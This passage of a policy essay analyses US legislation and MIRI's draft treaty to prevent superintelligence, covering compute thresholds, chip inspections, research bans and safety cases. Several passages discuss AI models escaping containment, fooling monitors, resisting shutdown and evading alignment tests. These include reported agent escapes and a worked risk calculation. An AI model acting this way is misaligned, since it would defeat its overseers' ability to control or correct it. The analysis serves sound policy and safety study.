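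The objection is much stronger against the pause, which would also stop systems that people probably can control and that have military and economic value. If the pause lasted long enough, Chinese companies could overtake American ones in cyber defence or weapons research without building a superintelligence. But American companies would begin the pause ahead. Trump said in the same speech that the United States was leading China "by a lot". If so, the United States could keep its lead through a short pause more easily than he suggests. If a rival would need about a year to catch up, as the AI Futures Project estimates, a pause as long as the delay at the consumer bureau would be long enough for the United States to lose that lead.

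Sanders compares the problem to nuclear arms control, pointing out that Ronald Reagan negotiated with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. This example supports a mutual ban much better than it supports the United States pausing alone. Their 1987 treaty required both countries to destroy missiles and let in inspectors, and Reagan had not stopped deploying American missiles first.

President Nixon's decision on biological weapons is a closer precedent. In 1969 he ended the American programme without waiting for a treaty, and countries agreed on a global ban three years later. The Soviet Union signed the ban but secretly expanded its own programme. This suggests that stopping first can help produce an agreement, and that an agreement without inspections may not restrain a rival.

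The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements. It would also make export controls, such as limits on selling advanced chips, part of the policy for preventing superintelligence abroad. These controls could slow China without its consent, though probably not stop it.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He had already urged Presidents Trump and Xi to reach an enforceable deal.

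Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that letting companies set limits based on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument for regulating companies at home, but it doesn't answer the worry about China.

### The White House and the next Congress

In June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The process could help officials learn about a model in advance, but companies can decline to share, and those with the most worrying test results may have the strongest reason to decline.

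The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary too. Trump also announced plans for an AI Force and an "AI czar" to lead federal policy.

Trump's public position is close to the opposite of the bill's. He told the United Nations that, on superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." He also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. Common Dreams concluded that he seemed unaware that the word already had a specific meaning. He may therefore have been expressing enthusiasm for AI in general more than a considered wish to build a system smarter than everyone. Either way, he is very unlikely to sign the bill.

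In September, Common Dreams reported that the sponsors wanted the bill to be a top priority if Democrats won back Congress. According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Democrats won both chambers in November. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona then called for a pause, federal regulation and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

The bill's prospects have improved only a little. Both versions were still in committee after the election, and they will expire when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most bills need 60 votes in the 100-member Senate, so Democrats will almost certainly need some Republican votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Unless Trump changes his mind, perhaps after a serious AI accident, the bill probably can't become law before he leaves office in January 2029.

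Voters did not clearly ask for this bill either. Communities around the country voted on roughly 45 measures about data centres, and about 33 restrictive ones passed. Landes points out that these campaigns mostly concerned electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. People who supported the restrictions for those reasons may have no opinion on superintelligence.

A narrower law has a better chance of passing. Early in September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, citing the AI agents that had escaped from controlled environments. The FRONTIER Act and the Risk Evaluation Act each have sponsors from both parties. Sanders has also looked for Republican allies, and in September he attended an AI conference alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

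## A draft treaty to delay superintelligence, and what would lift it

The American and British bills would both commit their governments to work towards an international agreement on superintelligence, but neither includes a draft. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, had already written one in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence until it can continue safely. The researchers think this could take decades. No government appears to have endorsed the draft.

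### The limits on training

The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can safely test for that, and the British definition has the same problem. Scher and colleagues therefore presume that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build a superintelligence, so an inspector only has to count operations.

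| Activity | Operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model, including any that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ | Banned |

The ban would start at 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level in the Sanders–Casar pause. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that level by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, since many are available for anyone to download and nobody can recall them. A separate limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from making them much stronger.

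Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit the number of operations used to train it. They don't know how many operations it would take to build a superintelligence. In MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, they compare this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and recommend slamming on the brakes. They set the limit well below the training runs of the most capable models of 2025, even though they did not consider those models dangerous enough to cause this kind of catastrophe. A training run at the limit would have cost about a million dollars.

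Suppose a company in Boston wants to use 10²³ operations to train a general-purpose model for small businesses. It would first have to give the treaty's technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the operations needed. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing. The company could use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could stop the run if the model began to show worrying abilities. The body could also make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as medical AI or safety evaluations, even above 10²⁴ operations.

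### Chips and inspections

Counting operations works only if inspectors know where the chips are. The draft measures computing capacity in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips would count as a group if they were in the same place, were connected at more than 25 gigabits a second, or worked on a task together.

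Sixteen H100s running at a realistic speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Hobbyists would therefore be unlikely to break the rules by accident, and anyone trying to cheat with a small hidden cluster would need a long time.

Governments would have 120 days to find and register every larger cluster, and would update the register every 90 days. Anyone moving AI chips would need approval and must give 14 days' notice. The technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because a few companies dominate production. Members would normally supply no AI chips to countries outside the treaty, and would need authorisation to sell them other chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced processes.

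Inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some of the declared work to check that a declared facility was doing what its operator claimed. They could also slow the connections between chips. Training a model needs much faster connections than running one, so a company could still run an existing chatbot but couldn't train its successor. If inspectors couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

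Undeclared chips are the hardest to monitor. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a site with 10,000 H100s from its size and power use. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They allow two years to find the smallest clusters, despite the 120-day deadline. They also estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

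| H100s in a hidden cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 100 | 117 days |

A country that suspected another of cheating could request a surprise inspection. If the treaty's Executive Council called for one, the accused country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. But the Council, which would begin with only the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, lets a surprise inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it.

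The two countries would therefore rely heavily on spying on each other, as the draft expects. The draft also protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. These may be its best safeguards, because a secret project large enough to matter would need many people to keep quiet.

### Forbidden research

Researchers can make AI more capable without using more computation, so the draft restricts four kinds of research:

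- better ways to train general-purpose models, if they would bring superintelligence significantly closer or make it much cheaper to build
- training methods that spread the work over many sites or get around the limits
- better methods of making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Governments would have to prohibit funding, publishing or teaching banned research. Work on a specific application, such as drug discovery, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

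Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building the best models. Governments could plausibly track that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of the field. A few people with ordinary computers could work on an entirely different approach to AI, and they would be very hard to find.

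American nuclear law provides a precedent. Since 1946, it has treated information about atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Courts have not settled whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide it.

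### How a fixed limit weakens

Without research restrictions, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would allow more capable models every year. Developers keep finding better algorithms and better data, so they need fewer operations to reach the same ability. If the number needed falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in log 10 ÷ log r years.

Nobody knows r precisely. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of 3 from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and co-authors. December 2025 work by Ho and others points to about 6, while MIRI's own estimate is between 16 and 60. Part of the gap may come from what each estimate counts. For example, a developer can save a lot of computation by training a small model on a larger model's answers, but only after someone has built the larger model.

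| Yearly fall in operations needed | Time for a tenfold saving | How often to halve the limit | Effect of leaving it unchanged for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | Every 7.6 months | Like raising it 27 times |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | Every 4.6 months | Like raising it 216 times |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | Every 3 months | Like raising it about 4,100 times |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | Every 2 months | Like raising it 216,000 times |

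The third column shows how often a regulator would have to halve the limit to keep the permitted level of ability roughly constant. At the slowest rate, the regulator could keep up by cutting the limit by about 42% twice a year. At the fastest, it would have to halve the limit about six times a year. The last column assumes that progress continues at the same rate for three years, which is doubtful for the higher estimates.

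Progress also comes in jumps. The 2024 study estimated that the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the slowest rate. A regulator with a fixed schedule could be badly out of date the week after such a discovery.

Regulators can't lower the treaty's compute limit indefinitely. At the slowest rate of algorithmic progress, after 4.2 years a developer could do with 10²² operations what had taken 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s could then do in a week what the treaty was meant to prevent, and one H100 could do it in about four months. To enforce ever lower limits, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong, which is their main reason for restricting research.

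The restrictions would not stop progress made before the treaty took effect. MIRI roughly imagined the treaty taking effect one to two years after the draft was published, and one year has now passed. At the slowest rate of progress, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations today can do what took 3 × 10²⁴ when the draft appeared, which is roughly what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. At MIRI's highest estimate, it can do what took 6 × 10²⁵, about three times the amount used to train GPT-4.

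The Sanders–Casar pause has the same weakness, with a higher threshold and annual adjustments.

### Revising the limits fast enough

The draft treaty would let the head of the technical body change the training limits, the 16-chip limit or the boundaries of forbidden research immediately if waiting would be dangerous. An emergency change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. This procedure is fast enough, because even if the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model fell 60-fold a year, it would fall by only about 30% in those 30 days.

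Scher and colleagues think requiring consensus protects the treaty from short-term pressure to loosen it. That would be right for a limit on something like warheads, but a compute limit becomes less effective if research continues in secret. If the head of the technical body cut the limit to 10²³ and China objected, the limit would return to 10²⁴ a month later, and a deadlock would then favour whoever was cheating. The negotiators could fix this by making emergency cuts permanent unless both governments voted to reverse them.

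All members would meet every three years to review the treaty, but they could only recommend amendments. An amendment would take effect once every Council member agreed, and the only Council members at first would be the United States and China. A country such as India could therefore join and later be bound by new rules it had never accepted. It could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its larger chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

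Scher and colleagues are unusually open about what might go wrong. Besides the limited value of counting operations and the difficulty of finding small clusters, they acknowledge that:

- a superintelligence might need fewer than 10²⁴ operations, so the limit is a gamble
- engineers have not settled exactly how to count operations, and extra computation after training or during use can also make a model more capable
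- a country that kept its chips could start cheating quickly
- the definition of AI may be so broad that it covers spellcheckers
- inspections could leak commercial or military secrets
- people would lose useful AI, and the United States would give up its lead

Another weakness has probably become more serious since they wrote the draft. They designed the rules mainly to stop training, because in August 2025 existing models didn't obviously seem able to do much to advance AI research. Developers now use existing models to help build the next ones. If the existing models are good enough researchers, inspectors would need to know what people are asking them to do, which is much more intrusive than checking whether a chip is training or running a model.

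### Who could end the ban

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers would need a record of several years of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. There would also need to be an established consensus that their methods work on a superintelligence. The other conditions are strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. World leaders could add conditions on matters such as unemployment.

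The safety conditions for relaxing the treaty are advice to the United States and China, and none of them are in the treaty's fifteen articles. The treaty has unlimited duration, and the two governments could relax it whenever they both agreed, for any reason.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, sets a simpler condition for lifting a ban. Its signatories, who range from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, want a prohibition that lasts until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable.

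| Condition | Who decides? | On what evidence? | Could anyone meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad scientific consensus (Statement) | Not specified | Probably surveys or an expert panel | Only if experts agree about a system nobody has built |
| Strong public buy-in (Statement) | Not specified | Polls or votes | Yes, though support doesn't show that the system is safe |
| Record of solving alignment problems (draft treaty's commentary) | The United States and China | Research on weaker systems | Perhaps, after many years |
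| Agreement to amend (draft treaty's text) | The United States and China | Whatever they choose | Yes, at any time |

The scientific condition would be hard to meet today. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperforms people at every task. Many of them would have to change their minds before there could be a consensus. Someone would also have to decide whether researchers who own shares in AI companies count toward it.

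An international panel could make the judgement, as the UN's climate panel does for climate science. But governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, and if they did the same here, a government that badly wanted superintelligence would have a strong reason to argue about the wording.

Public support is easier to measure, but polls would probably get very different answers about "AI that cures cancer" and "AI that nobody can switch off", even though both could describe the same system. It is also unclear which public to ask, because a vote in the United States to lift the ban would expose people in Kenya to the same danger.

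The American pause would end when officials finished setting up a department, which they could do without learning anything about safety. The Beijing scientists put the burden of proving safety on developers, who can't currently meet it. A good condition for lifting a ban would have to fall between these, and choosing one depends on what people will accept as proof.

### Numerical risk limits

One option is to set a maximum probability of catastrophe and require developers to show they are below it. Regulators have done something similar for nuclear power since the 1970s. Engineers start with an event, such as a broken cooling pipe, and trace what happens if each safety system works or fails. They estimate the chance of each failure and multiply along each path to get the chance of a meltdown.

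Suppose a regulator allows a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model escapes for good. The developer estimates a 1 in 10 chance that the model tries to escape, a 1 in 100 chance that the monitoring misses it, and a 1 in 100 chance that engineers then can't shut it down. Multiplying these gives 1 in 100,000, so the model passes. But a model clever enough to fool the monitoring may also be clever enough to have copied itself elsewhere. If the chance that engineers can't shut down such a model is 1 in 2, the total is 1 in 2,000 and the model fails. Nobody has the data to choose between 1 in 100 and 1 in 2.

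In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed problems like this. They explain that nuclear and aerospace engineers can list most of the ways their systems fail, whereas a general-purpose AI can fail in ways that nobody listed and that its own output hides. Bayesian networks, which diagram how the probability of one event depends on others, could represent the link between fooling the monitoring and resisting shutdown. Experts would still have to supply the probabilities, and well-calibrated estimates are difficult to get from them.

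Risk modelling is at an early stage. The EU's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what the state of the art is. They compare two leading proposals and list the questions researchers would have to answer before anyone could use either on a large scale. They concentrate on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some kinds of loss of control, so even good answers would not cover every risk.

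Others have also found thresholds hard to set. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading AI developers, attributes the difficulty to the lack of historical data and the possibility of unprecedented failures. Companies have an interest in avoiding a strict numerical limit, but independent researchers make the same point. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which reports the views of 166 experts, says it is still unclear what thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them.

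Even with perfect estimates, governments would have to choose how much risk to accept. A one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people is equivalent to an average of 8,000 deaths a year. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and few people would disagree, but they don't say what chance would be low enough.

### Safety cases and mathematical proof

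A safety case can include numbers but doesn't have to. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to have one before they continue frontier training. This requirement would apply earlier than most laws would, and it would cover a model that escapes before its release.

A developer could argue that its model couldn't cause a catastrophe, that the company's controls would stop the model, or that the model wouldn't try. Developers can test the first claim fairly well for weak models, but it becomes less believable as models improve. They can support the second by having experts attack the controls. For a superintelligence, they would need the third, because controls designed by people might not hold it. But there is no accepted way to show that a model wouldn't try to cause a catastrophe if the model knows how to pass tests.

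When the OpenAI agent reached the internet that same month, staff could see what had failed because the company had written down its assumption that this couldn't happen. But OpenAI had judged its safety case good enough to start the run, and an outside reviewer might well have accepted it too. A law requiring safety cases would therefore need reviewers who could try to break the controls themselves, and a rule for what happens when they succeed.

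Mathematical proof would be much stronger evidence. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, did exactly what its specification required. To do the same for an AI system, mathematicians would need a precise description of the system, the world it acts in, and the harm it must avoid. A frontier model has hundreds of billions or more parameters that no engineer wrote, and nobody has a precise description of the world or of harm to humanity.

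Proofs can still help with parts of the problem, such as showing that the software around a model blocks certain commands, but they can't yet show that the model won't persuade an employee to unblock those commands. If governments required a full proof, they would in practice ban superintelligence for the foreseeable future.

### Intrusive powers and a ban that might never end

The enforcement powers would worry even people who don't care much about AI. Governments would track researchers' jobs, restrict what they publish, and let foreign inspectors into private data centres. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, members could sabotage or bomb a facility in any country, including one that never joined. Members would agree not to retaliate against strikes that met the treaty's conditions, but a country with nuclear weapons might retaliate anyway.

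Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse some of these powers. They reply that the present course is worse, because an obedient superintelligence could give between one and ten people control over everyone else. That comparison is fair if the alternative is an uncontrolled race, but it is less persuasive against a milder treaty that tracked large data centres and required safety cases without restricting researchers. Rejecting the milder treaty requires accepting their argument that better algorithms would soon make large data centres unnecessary.

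They argue that countries would use military force against such a serious threat whatever a treaty allowed, so it is safer to write down the limits. The draft requires an attacker to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the danger has passed, and it prohibits occupying territory. The Council would review each attack afterwards, but the United States and China could each veto any finding that they had acted wrongly.

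Another objection is that the halt might never end, because the most convincing evidence that a superintelligence is safe would come from building one. Until then, researchers can only show that their alignment methods work on weaker systems, and a method that works on every permitted model might fail on the first model intelligent enough to recognize and evade it.

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so governments should prepare for a long halt, which they can shorten if alignment research goes well. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. This is a reasonable argument for caution, though it leaves open how anyone would know that the research had gone well.

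The argument that safety researchers need stronger models also applies to this treaty. Some researchers who want to slow AI down would still build such models as long as people can control them, and worry that a long halt could collapse before anyone had learned enough. Scher and colleagues reply that the first models that could help might not solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones might be too dangerous to use. Their exemption for safety evaluations could allow some of this work if both governments agreed to it.

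The most obvious objection is that the United States and China won't sign. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which keeps the same limits, responds that governments often lack the will to act "right up until" they suddenly find it, perhaps after a near miss. It describes a gradual path in which the two countries first jointly promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then warn each other before major training runs, and later test ways to verify limits. So far they have agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions and to continue talking. If a treaty takes several more years, a limit of 10²⁴ operations will probably be too high by the time they sign it.
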